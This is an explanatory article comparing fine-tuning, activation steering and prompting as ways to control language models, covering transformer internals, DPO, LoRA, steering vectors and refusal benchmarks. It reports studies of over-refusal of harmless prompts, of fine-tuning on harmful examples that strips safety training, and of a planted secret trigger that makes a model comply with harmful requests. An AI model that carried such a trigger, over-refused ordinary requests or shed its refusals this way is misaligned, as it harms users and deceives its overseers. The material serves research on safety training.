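# Fine-Tuning and Activation Steering Compared as Ways to Control Language Models

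## Where a language model's behaviour can be changed

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of it. Developers first train the model on a large body of writing, and then nearly always want to change how it behaves. They may want it to refuse to help someone make a weapon, or to answer customers in a warmer tone. Fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour by training it further, which alters the numbers stored in it. Activation steering ("steering" for short) alters the intermediate results that the model computes while it runs, and leaves the stored numbers unchanged.

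Researchers have run most of the direct comparisons on open models with roughly 2 to 70 billion parameters (stored numbers). Steering requires access to a model's internals, which the companies behind the largest commercial models rarely give to outsiders. Findings from the smaller models may not hold for these larger ones.

### From text to a next-token probability

Almost all current language models are transformers, a neural-network design from 2017. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation in full.

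The model splits the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up each token in the embedding matrix, a table with one row of *d* numbers for every token in the vocabulary. That row becomes the vector for the token's position in the text. In the 32-layer model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, *d* is 4,096.

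These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately: it multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. Neither block replaces the vector. Each adds its result to what is already there, so that after layer ℓ, in the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026),

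$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}.$$

The running total *h* is the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, and what a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. They put its width at hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

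After the last layer the model rescales the vector (layer normalization, LN) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix *W<sub>U</sub>*, which gives one score per vocabulary token. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum:

$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L)).$$

The model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last position has access to the whole input. The model therefore uses that position to predict the next token.

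All the matrices in this account are weights. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every user and every prompt. The vectors are activations, and the model computes them afresh for each input. A 2,000-token prompt to the 32-layer model above produces about 262 million numbers in the residual stream alone, counting one vector per token per layer, and the next prompt produces a different set. (One trap in the vocabulary: the "attention weights" that determine how much each earlier position contributes depend on the input, so they are activations despite the name.)

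### Weights, activations and the prompt

A developer can change a language model's behaviour through its weights, its activations or its input. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, picture the model's computation as a path across a landscape. In this picture, fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, steering diverts the path partway along, and prompting moves the starting point.

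Fine-tuning replaces a weight matrix *W* with *W* + Δ*W*, and the change applies to every input. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular form of fine-tuning, trains fewer parameters by building Δ*W* from two thin matrices. The most common kind of steering replaces the activation *h* at a chosen layer with *h* + α*v*, where *v* is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. Setting α to zero restores the original model. Prompting adds tokens, such as an instruction to be cheerful, which change the activations through the model's ordinary processing. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists another option, adjusting the output probabilities just before the model picks a token.

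Prompting has to be the baseline for fine-tuning and steering because it needs no training run and no access to the model's internals. If one sentence of English achieves the goal, the extra engineering is unnecessary. Prompting outperformed both in *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which tested control methods on 500 concepts with two Gemma-2 models of 2 and 9 billion parameters and scored them from 0 to 2. Prompting averaged 0.89, the fine-tuning methods between 0.62 and 0.74, and the best steering method 0.54. A simple steering vector, the difference between average activations with and without the concept, averaged 0.24.

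Steering has improved since then, though less than its benchmark scores suggest. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on the same two models. Some newer steering methods beat prompting on AxBench's own score, but none of them expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing worse side effects (unintended changes in behaviour), averaged over eleven measures.

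Prompting has weaknesses too. The strength of its effect can't be adjusted continuously, and users can sometimes persuade a model to ignore its instructions. Still, a comparison of fine-tuning and steering should include prompting, because a single well-written instruction could work better than either.

### An attribute and a safety behaviour

An attribute is a property of the output that someone can score from the text alone, such as sentiment, formality or mention of a topic. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) gave a model the opening words "The potato" and controlled the sentiment of what followed. When pushed towards positive sentiment, the model wrote about a beloved family recipe for potato chips. When pushed towards negative sentiment, it called the potato "a pretty bad idea" that can make you fat and even kill you.

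Refusing harmful requests is a safety behaviour, and whether a model should refuse depends on the request. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", an everyday programming question that shares vocabulary with violent ones. A model that refuses it has made a mistake, though the same refusal would be correct if the question were about killing something.

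Liang and colleagues list safety, alongside sentiment and style, as a condition on the output. This works well enough for toxic language, which can be scored without seeing the prompt, but not for refusal, which has to be judged against the prompt. A model that refused everything would refuse every harmful request but be useless, so a constant push in one direction is a crude way to control refusal, though it may be fine for a cheerful tone. People also work hard to get around refusals, while hardly anyone tries to stop a chatbot from being cheerful.

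### Concepts as directions

The usual explanation for why adding a vector to the residual stream has an intelligible effect is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that many concepts correspond to directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace its popularity to the finding that, in older language models, the difference between the word vectors for "king" and "queen" roughly equals the difference between those for "man" and "woman". Adding a fixed male-to-female vector to the vector for "king" therefore gives a result near the vector for "queen".

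Some simple algebra connects this to steering. Layers read the residual stream through linear projections, apart from the rescaling. Suppose a later layer detects a concept by taking the dot product of *h* with some vector *w*. After steering, it gets

$$w \cdot (h + \alpha v) = w \cdot h + \alpha\,(w \cdot v),$$

so the reading shifts in proportion to the steering strength, by the same amount whatever the input. The same line of algebra shows where side effects can come from. Any other vector *w′* that is not perpendicular to *v* shifts as well. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* mutually perpendicular directions, and *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that a layer can in principle hold exponentially more linearly readable features than it has neurons. If real models pack concepts in anything like that densely, some overlap is unavoidable.

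The hypothesis is an approximation, and its accuracy varies from case to case. The thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) judges the strong form, that all features are directions, "almost certainly false" for transformers. Days of the week, for example, lie on a circle. The weak form says only that some features are directions, and Lee and colleagues object that no counterexample could refute it. They argue that a testable claim has to name the model, the layer, the feature and the data. One of their examples is a small model trained on the board game Othello. Linear classifiers reading its activations were only 62 to 75% accurate at identifying which squares held black or white pieces, but 99% accurate at identifying which held "my" pieces or "yours". The model did have a linear representation, but of a slightly different feature from the one researchers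 first looked for.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a direction for each of 11 sets of refusals and finds distinct directions rather than a single shared one. The directions for refusals on safety grounds are closer to one another than to those for refusals where the model lacks an ability or the request is too vague.

A direction that detects a concept in the activations may also be poor at controlling it. In tests by Wu and colleagues, linear classifiers and difference-in-means vectors both scored about 0.94 at detecting concepts, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Used as steering vectors, the classifiers' directions scored 0.10 out of 2 and the difference vectors 0.24. A direction that separates examples well may not be one the model uses to produce its output. Ostermann and colleagues reply that steering needs only enough approximate linearity,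 in enough places, for an added vector to have a predictable effect. That seems right as a minimum requirement, but researchers still have to test whether it holds for each new behaviour.

### The measures

Attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. The requests may be blunt, or disguised as a "jailbreak", a prompt written to get past the refusal. A second model usually judges the responses. Yang and colleagues count the responses that their judge model classifies as unsafe. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) scores refusal and harm separately, because a response that fails to refuse has not necessarily helped. Its harmful label still covers responses that merely begin to comply or repeat the request. Attack success rates from papers with different judges are at best loosely comparable.

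Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A common test is XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that look dangerous and 200 unsafe prompts. Some papers call the share of safe prompts that a model refuses the false refusal rate. This rate means little without the attack success rate, and vice versa, because refusing more requests of every kind lowers the attack success rate but raises the false refusal rate.

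MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many school and professional subjects, scored by the percentage of correct answers. It tests whether the model has kept its knowledge. A change meant only to make a model more polite should not change its MMLU score, so a drop is a side effect.

For attributes, most recent work uses the scheme from AxBench, in which a judge model gives each response three scores of 0, 1 or 2. The concept score is 0 if the concept is absent, 1 if the response mentions it and 2 if the response clearly incorporates it. The fluency score measures whether the text is coherent, and the instruction score measures whether it still addresses what the user asked. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. A response with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, while one with 2, 2 and 0 gets 0, where an ordinary average would give it 1.33. A method therefore cannot score well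 by producing incoherent text that expresses the concept. *Steerable by Design* (2026) still used the scheme in November 2026, but with a newer judge model than the GPT-4o-mini used by Yang and colleagues. This difference in judges is another reason to compare methods within a paper before comparing across papers.

### From classifier gradients to steering vectors

The idea of controlling a network through its internals is older than today's chatbots. Ostermann and colleagues trace it to image generators, where moving along a direction in the internal space could change a facial expression. They also trace it to the "sentiment neuron" of 2017, a single unit in a text model. Researchers could set the sentiment of the output by fixing that unit at a chosen value.

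Plug and Play Language Models, the system behind the potato examples, brought the approach to a transformer in 2019. Dathathri and colleagues used GPT-2, an OpenAI model, in a version with 345 million parameters, and left its weights untouched. Alongside it they ran a small attribute model, either a list of topic words or a one-layer classifier with about a thousand parameters per attribute. For every token, the system first ran GPT-2 forward and let the attribute model estimate how likely the text was to have the desired attribute. It then worked backwards to find which change in GPT-2's cached activations would raise that likelihood, and shifted them a small step that way:

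$$\Delta H \leftarrow \Delta H + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla \log p(a \mid H + \Delta H)}{\lVert \nabla \log p(a \mid H + \Delta H) \rVert^{\gamma}}.$$

Here *H* is the cache of activations through which earlier tokens influence later ones, *a* is the attribute, α is the step size and γ controls the normalization. After 3 to 10 such steps, GPT-2 ran forward again from the shifted activations and generated the next token. Another term kept the output distribution close to the original model's, because without it the text soon became incoherent.

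Early experiments with shifting a model's activations already showed a trade-off between control and quality. Human raters found the intended topic in 11.1% of ordinary GPT-2 samples and in 46.9% of samples with shifted activations, while fluency fell from 3.60 to 3.39 on a five-point scale. Fluency fell further when the target was sentiment, from 3.54 to 2.79, as accuracy rose from 19.3% to 39.6%.

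The same paper includes an early comparison with fine-tuning. Human raters saw the intended sentiment in 84.4% of Plug and Play samples, each the best of several attempts, and in 13.3% of samples from a GPT-2 fine-tuned for positivity. But an automatic classifier found it in 77.8% of the fine-tuned model's samples, about the same as Plug and Play's 78.8% across both sentiments. The size of Plug and Play's advantage therefore depends heavily on whether people or a classifier judge the samples.

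Another line of work built a separate latent space, a space of internal representations, for whole sentences. *Controllable Text Generation via Probability Density Estimation in the Latent Space* (2022) trains an encoder that maps each sentence to a point, from which a frozen language model can reconstruct the sentence. Sentences with a given attribute form irregular clouds in this space, and a point halfway between two clouds may belong to neither. The method therefore learns an invertible function, a normalizing flow, that maps each cloud to a simple bell-shaped distribution. It picks a point from that distribution, maps the point back to the latent space, and converts it into a prefix of learned vectors that guides the language model. In the paper's automatic tests, the basic version scored 97.1% on sentiment and 95.9% on topic, against 80.0% and 70.6% for Plug and Play. It did slightly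 worse at avoiding toxicity (90.7% against 93.2%). The latent space belongs to the added encoder, so these results provide little evidence about directions in the residual stream.

Steering vectors, which spread from 2023, are much simpler. In one basic version, Activation Addition, researchers ran a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added the difference to the model's activations as it generated text. This needs a single addition at the chosen layer, whereas Plug and Play needed several backward passes for every token.

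## How fine-tuning changes behaviour

A training algorithm works out Δ*W*, the change that fine-tuning adds to a weight matrix *W*. Developers supply examples and a loss, a number that is lower the closer the model's output comes to what they want. The algorithm calculates the gradient, which gives the effect on the loss of a slight change in each weight. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times:

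$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,\nabla_W \mathcal{L}.$$

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and Δ*W* is the sum of all the steps. Developers choose the examples and the loss but don't choose Δ*W* directly, so training may well produce an unexpected change in behaviour if that change also lowers the loss.

### Three training objectives

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate sample responses. For a prompt *x* and a sample response *y* made of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the loss is

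$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where π<sub>θ</sub> is the probability that the model with weights θ gives to each token after the ones before it. This rewards reproducing the sample word for word. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a model with no fine-tuning that receives the question "What is the capital of France?" It may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are common in its training text. After SFT it answers "Paris". For safety, developers add harmful requests paired with refusals.

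SFT needs someone to write a good response, and it is often easier to say which of two responses is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such comparisons. OpenAI applied it to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT, the subject of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). According to Lambert, the recipe began with SFT on about 10,000 examples. People then compared responses to 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model on their choices. A reward model is a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single score, *r*(*x*, *y*). It converts the scores of a preferred response *y<sub>w</sub>* and a rejected response *y<sub>l</sub>* into a predicted probability that people will prefer the former:

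$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

In the last stage, the language model wrote its own responses to 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted its weights to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

This objective rewards responses that the reward model scores highly and penalises moving away from π<sub>ref</sub>, the model after SFT. The penalty is the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, weighted by β. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards strange text that the reward model scores too highly.

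Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets rid of both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution, in which each response's original probability is multiplied by exp(*r*/β) and then rescaled. Let *s*(*y*) be the change in a response's log-probability between π<sub>ref</sub> and the trained model. Solving for the reward then gives

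$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(s(y) + \log Z(x)\big).$$

The rescaling term *Z* is impractical to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. What remains is a loss that needs only the probabilities from the two models:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big).$$

DPO rewards widening the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, relative to the gap in the original model.

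### One preference pair in numbers

Suppose a user asks how to break into a house. The preferred response is a refusal and the rejected one is a set of instructions. In this invented example, the original model gives the refusal a log-probability of −20 and the instructions −15, which makes the instructions about 148 times as likely (*e*⁵). β is 0.1, and the margin is the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss.

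| State of the model | Log-probability of refusal | Log-probability of instructions | Margin | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −20 | −15 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Refusal rises, instructions fall | −18 | −21 | 0.8 | 0.371 |
| Both fall | −22 | −25 | 0.8 | 0.371 |

In the second row the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 6) = 0.8, and the refusal is now about 20 times as likely as the instructions. DPO also scales each update by σ(−margin), which falls as the margin grows (here from 0.5 to 0.31), so pairs the model still ranks wrongly have the most influence.

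The third row has the same DPO loss even though the refusal has become about seven times less likely since the start. Lambert reports that DPO typically lowers the probability of both responses, and lowers that of the rejected one more. The lost probability has to go to other responses, which may not appear in the training data. The practical consequences are not well understood.

SFT would use only the refusal from this pair and train the model to make it more likely, so the loss goes from 20 to 18 in the second row and up to 22 in the third. In RLHF, the result depends on the reward model. If the reward model scores the refusal 2 and the instructions −1, it predicts that people will prefer the refusal 95% of the time. In the second row, a sampled refusal then gets a reward of 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.8 after the penalty, and the instructions get −1 + 0.1 × 6 = −0.4.

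Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters and found it at least as good as RLHF. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning did slightly better in later comparisons. DPO is still common because it is much simpler. Leading models now go through many rounds of training that combine several methods, including reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

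### LoRA

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, so Δ*W* has as many numbers as *W*. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, guessed that the useful part of Δ*W* is much simpler than that. LoRA therefore freezes *W* and multiplies its two thin matrices to get the change,

$$\Delta W = BA,$$

where *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, and the rank *r* is small. *A* starts with random values and *B* with zeros, so at first the model behaves exactly as before. Training then adjusts only *A* and *B*.

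A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, LoRA trains 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 parameters for that matrix, or 0.39% of the full number, according to the formula in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023). Training fewer parameters had little effect on accuracy in the original LoRA tests. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 91.1 on a set of language-understanding tasks after full fine-tuning and 91.3 after LoRA, which trained 4.7 million parameters.

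For an input vector *x*, the adapted matrix outputs *Wx* + *BAx*. The added term *BAx* is always a combination of the columns of *B*, which span at most eight dimensions, and *x* determines how much of each column is added. After training, developers can add *BA* to *W*, which leaves an ordinary model of the original size.

### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues studied where in a response safety training has its effect in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). They compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B (open models from Meta and Google) with the base versions, which had no safety training. They gave both versions the same harmful answers and measured the KL divergence between their predictions at each token. The divergence was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones. Once a harmful answer was under way, the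 chat model continued it in much the same way as the base model.

The opening words of a response strongly affect the rest because models tend to continue as they began. The Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests. When researchers made its responses begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", that rate fell to 2.1% without any training. When they made the chat model's responses begin with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time.

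Qi and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the training data. People who write sample refusals do not begin them with harmful instructions, so SFT has no examples of a model stopping partway through a harmful answer. RLHF scores the model's own responses, and once these nearly always open with a refusal, it has few harmful openings to penalise.

If that explanation is right, adding the missing examples should help, and it did. The researchers fine-tuned the Llama-2 chat model on 256 examples in which a refusal often followed the beginning of a harmful answer, along with ordinary instructions to preserve its other behaviour. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued it harmfully 42.1% of the time before this fine-tuning and 2.8% afterwards. With the first 40 tokens, the rate fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell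 from 51.8% to 49.5%.

In one experiment, ordinary further fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 88.9%. When training included a penalty that kept the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to the original model's, the rate reached only 4.6%.

In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) build on this by protecting particular tokens as well as positions. They identified the 50 tokens whose probability safety training had raised most on harmful requests, including "I", "cannot" and "but". Boosting those tokens throughout the responses of a base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, cut the attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%. Boosting 50 random tokens did not lower the rate (35.0%).

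The PACT method adds a penalty during later fine-tuning if the probabilities of these tokens move away from those of the original safe model. When the training examples are harmful, the safe model becomes a poor reference, because the harmful text in its input lowers its own probability of refusing. PACT therefore mixes in the safe model's predictions without the user's request in the input, most strongly near the start of the response.

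Wang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B on 4,500 school maths problems mixed with 500 harmful examples. Ordinary SFT raised maths accuracy from 56.6% to 81.7%, but also raised attack success on HarmBench from 7.0% to 94.5%. The 2024 penalty on the first five tokens did poorly on both measures, with 56.0% accuracy and 80.0% attack success. PACT kept accuracy at 80.9% and held attack success to 29.5%, far below the SFT rate but still four times the starting rate.

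A breakdown of the method on another task only partly supports the idea that a few tokens account for most of the safety. Restricting the penalty from the whole vocabulary to the 50 tokens lowered HarmBench attack success only from 73.0% to 69.0%. Giving more weight to the most important tokens lowered it to 51.5%. Most of the gain came from adding the predictions made without the request, which provided a better reference and lowered attack success to 10.5%. Concentrating those predictions near the start raised it slightly, to 13.5%.

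### Refusal from ten examples

If safety training mainly makes a familiar kind of opening more likely, it shouldn't need much data. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this on s1.1-7B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They fine-tuned it on three safety datasets, using either about 1,000 examples or 10. The table gives the average share of safe responses to three sets of harmful requests, and the share of XSTest's harmless but alarming-looking prompts that the model did not refuse.

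| Training data | Safe responses, 10 examples | Safe responses, full set | Harmless prompts not refused, 10 examples | Harmless prompts not refused, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 38.3% | 100% | 100% |
| DirectRefusal | 89.3% | 99.5% | 51.8% | 49.8% |
| STAR-1 | 98.2% | 98.4% | 30.2% | 49.2% |
| R1-ACT | 88.4% | 98.4% | 43.8% | 81.2% |

Xie and colleagues conclude that safety training activates knowledge the model already has. Ten training examples could hardly teach it which requests are dangerous, so it must have used some prior knowledge. But after those ten examples the model also refused about half or more of the harmless prompts, so it was not using that knowledge very precisely.

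They attribute this to the fixed wording of the refusals. Models trained on DirectRefusal and STAR-1 kept repeating stock phrases such as "I should not answer this question". The ten R1-ACT examples were all harmful requests, so a model could fit them perfectly by refusing everything. In the full R1-ACT set, the model first judges whether the request is harmful, and in some examples it judges the request harmless. That probably explains much of the improvement to 81.2%, but the full set is also almost 100 times larger, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

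### How refusal spreads to harmless requests

Harmful requests usually contain a lot of harmless language. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, give the example of a user who asks for help creating a fake testimonial video. "Can you help me" and "create a video" are harmless, but training pairs them with a refusal. To measure the effect, the researchers used GPT-4o to remove the harmful part of each training request. A Llama-3 model whose earlier safety training had been undone refused 3.6% of these cleaned-up requests. After SFT on refusals alone, it refused all of them. It also refused 96.4% of loose paraphrases that left out many of the original details.

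Developers usually try to prevent this by adding harmless instructions with helpful answers to the training data. The choice of instructions matters more than the number. Xue and colleagues found that a model trained with about 22,000 general-purpose examples refused 95.8% of school maths problems, having refused none before. With 248 examples made from the cleaned-up requests, it refused 1.0%. The smaller set also reduced refusals from 99.9% to 59.2% on the hard part of OR-Bench, a test of harmless prompts that look harmful, though the model had refused only 16.8% before safety training. However, it let through more harmful requests, with attack success on one benchmark at 8.0%, against 1.4% with the general-purpose data. The researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, so these are rough measures.

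*Discern Truth from Falsehood* traces the spread of refusal to the gradients. Suppose that a training step makes refusal more likely for a harmful prompt *x*. The effect on another prompt *x′* is roughly proportional to

$$K(x',x) = \nabla_\theta z(x')\,\nabla_\theta z(x)^{\top},$$

where *z* is the model's scores for the first token of the response. *K* is large when the same weights influence the scores for both prompts in similar ways. For harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes it was high at the start of safety training and stayed high throughout.

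The paper's remedy, contrastive refinement, is a separate stage before ordinary safety training (SFT with refusals). It trains the model to separate the activations of 500 harmful prompts from those of 250 harmless look-alikes at a middle layer. For Llama-3-8B, the share of OR-Bench's harmless prompts that the model answered rose from 59% to 85%, while safe responses to harmful prompts fell from 93% to 91%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the first figure rose from 34% to 71% and the second fell from 95% to 94%. As side effects, Llama-3-8B's MMLU score fell from 61% to 59%, and a judge model preferred its answers to those of the ordinary safety-trained version 46% of the time.

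Simply adding the same 250 look-alikes to the SFT data did much less. It left Llama-3-8B at 59% on OR-Bench and raised Qwen2.5-7B to 53%. This seems to conflict with the success of the 248 cleaned-up requests. It may be because the cleaned-up requests came from the requests the model was learning to refuse, whereas the 250 look-alikes came from XSTest and had no particular connection to the harmful training data.

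### New skills and conditional rules

A base model can already refuse, given the right opening words. Fine-tuning can also improve a model at tasks it does badly. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, it raised the Llama-2 chat model's score for writing database queries from 14.9 to 99.1. That score measures word overlap with a reference answer, so some of the gain may be from learning the expected format. Accuracy on school maths problems, a stricter test, rose from 25.5% to 41.7%. It isn't obvious how a single steering vector could do the same. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, the vector also has 4,096, a sixteenth of what LoRA trains for one matrix at rank 8. Any new facts or procedures would have to fit in those numbers.

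Fine-tuning can also teach a model a rule that depends on the context. In another of their experiments, the training data paired 100 harmful requests with refusals and 100 harmful requests containing a secret trigger with harmful answers. The Llama-2 chat model then complied with 7.6% of harmful requests without the trigger and 90.9% with it. Steering with a fixed vector adds the same α*v* whether or not the trigger is present. The effect may still vary between prompts because later layers are non-linear, but a developer cannot directly specify the condition by choosing *v* and α.

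## How steering changes behaviour

Fine-tuning uses a training algorithm to find Δ*W*, but the simplest way to find the steering vector *v* needs no training.

### Building a steering vector

To make a model write more formally, a developer might start with pairs of sentences such as "I would be grateful for your assistance" and "can you give me a hand". The two should differ in formality and in as little else as possible. The model processes each sentence, and the developer records its activation at one layer, either at a chosen token or averaged over several. The steering vector is the average formal activation minus the average informal one:

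$$v = \mu_{\text{formal}} - \mu_{\text{informal}}.$$

This equals the average of the differences within each pair, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* notes. The subtraction largely removes whatever both halves of a pair share, such as the topic. Accidental differences between the halves tend to average out over many pairs.

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used hundreds of pairs of texts, whereas Activation Addition had used one. Both texts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question but ended in different answer letters, so they differed by a single token, and the researchers recorded the activation at that token. A steering vector can also be computed without strict pairs. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) averages activations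 over a set of samples in the target style and subtracts the average for a contrasting set.

The developer then has to choose a layer, usually by trying them all. Panickssery and colleagues added each layer's vector with strengths of 1 and −1 and measured the effect on 50 new questions. The best layer was the 13th or one next to it in the 7-billion-parameter model, and usually the 14th or 15th in the 13-billion-parameter model. The activations for the two kinds of answer were mixed together in earlier layers and began to separate about a third of the way through the model.

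Finally, the developer adds α*v* to the activation of every token after the user's prompt. One vector was for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. When a user suggested eating only dessert, the smaller model called it a great idea at strength 2 and recommended a balanced diet at strength −2.

Steering too strongly ruins the text. *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition* (2024) steered a model towards formal English, and at strength 4 the model wrote "Upon having having having having having having the occasion". Steering towards informal English at the same strength produced a string of "kinda". Layer normalization probably explains much of this. Later layers rescale the activation before using it, so once α*v* is much longer than *h*, they receive almost the same input whatever the text so far. *Towards Understanding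 Steering Strength* (2026) derives the next-token probabilities in this limit. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) saw something similar in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*. As they scaled up one number in an activation of a Llama-2 model, the model's predictions settled on a fixed set of probabilities, which depended on which number they had scaled.

### Adding, projecting out and clamping

Suppose that the residual stream had only three dimensions and that the developer had two pairs of sentences.

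| | Formal version | Informal version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (5, 4, 1) | (1, 0, 2) | (4, 4, −1) |
| Pair 2 | (3, 6, 4) | (1, 2, 3) | (2, 4, 1) |
| Average | (4, 5, 2.5) | (1, 1, 2.5) | (3, 4, 0) |

The third dimension differs within each pair, but those differences cancel out in the average. The average difference has length 5, and dividing it by 5 gives a vector of length 1, *v* = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The dot product *v*·*h*, called the projection of *h* on *v*, is a rough formality score. It is 6.4 for the average formal sentence and 1.4 for the average informal one.

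The model then generates two tokens. The first has activation (1, 3, 4) and a projection of 3, which is fairly informal. The second has activation (5, 5, 1) and a projection of 7, which is already formal. The developer could add the vector, *h′* = *h* + α*v*, here with α = 3, or project the direction out, *h′* = *h* − (*v*·*h*)*v*, which leaves no component along *v*. The developer could also clamp the projection to a chosen range, here 5 to 8. Clamping moves the activation along *v* only if its projection lies outside the range, and only as far as the nearest edge.

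| Operation | First token | Projection | Second token | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 3, 4) | 3 | (5, 5, 1) | 7 |
| Adding 3*v* | (2.8, 5.4, 4) | 6 | (6.8, 7.4, 1) | 10 |
| Projecting *v* out | (−0.8, 0.6, 4) | 0 | (0.8, −0.6, 1) | 0 |
| Clamping to 5–8 | (2.2, 4.6, 4) | 5 | (5, 5, 1) | 7 |

Addition shifts both tokens by the same amount, which moves the second far beyond the average formal sentence. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) criticises addition because the shift does not depend on how much of the behaviour is already present, so the steering strength does not determine the final result.

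Projecting out *v* sets both tokens to zero along that direction. The average informal sentence scored 1.4, so zero isn't neutral, and both tokens end up less formal than that average. Clamping leaves the second token unchanged, but someone has to choose the range.

All three operations change the activation only along *v*. Addition also makes the first activation longer, from 5.1 to 7.3. Spherical Steering, one of the methods Yang and colleagues tested, instead rotates the activation towards the target direction, which preserves its length.

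### Directions from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation from a dictionary of thousands of directions, using only a few at a time. It learns these directions, or features, without labelled examples. People can recognise what many of the features respond to, and a developer can use one as a steering vector. However, *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) cautions that there is no guarantee that the dictionary covers the desired attribute or that a particular feature will steer well.

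Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, used a public dictionary of 131,072 features to control formality in Gemma-2-9B. They collected sentences in English, Hebrew and Russian that use the same words either literally or as slang, such as "a big fire in London" and "That movie was straight fire". For each feature, they compared how often it was active on the literal and slang uses. At layer 20, ten features were among the 100 most slang-related in all three languages, compared with an average of 0.74 when they shuffled the labels.

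They averaged the ten directions, scaled the result to length 1, and added it at every generated token with strengths from −150 (formal) to 100 (informal). These strengths aren't comparable with the strength of 2 in the dessert example, which multiplied an unscaled difference. Given the opening "Yo, that party was...", the model continued with "a lot of fun. I met some interesting people" under formal steering and "LIT last night!" under informal steering.

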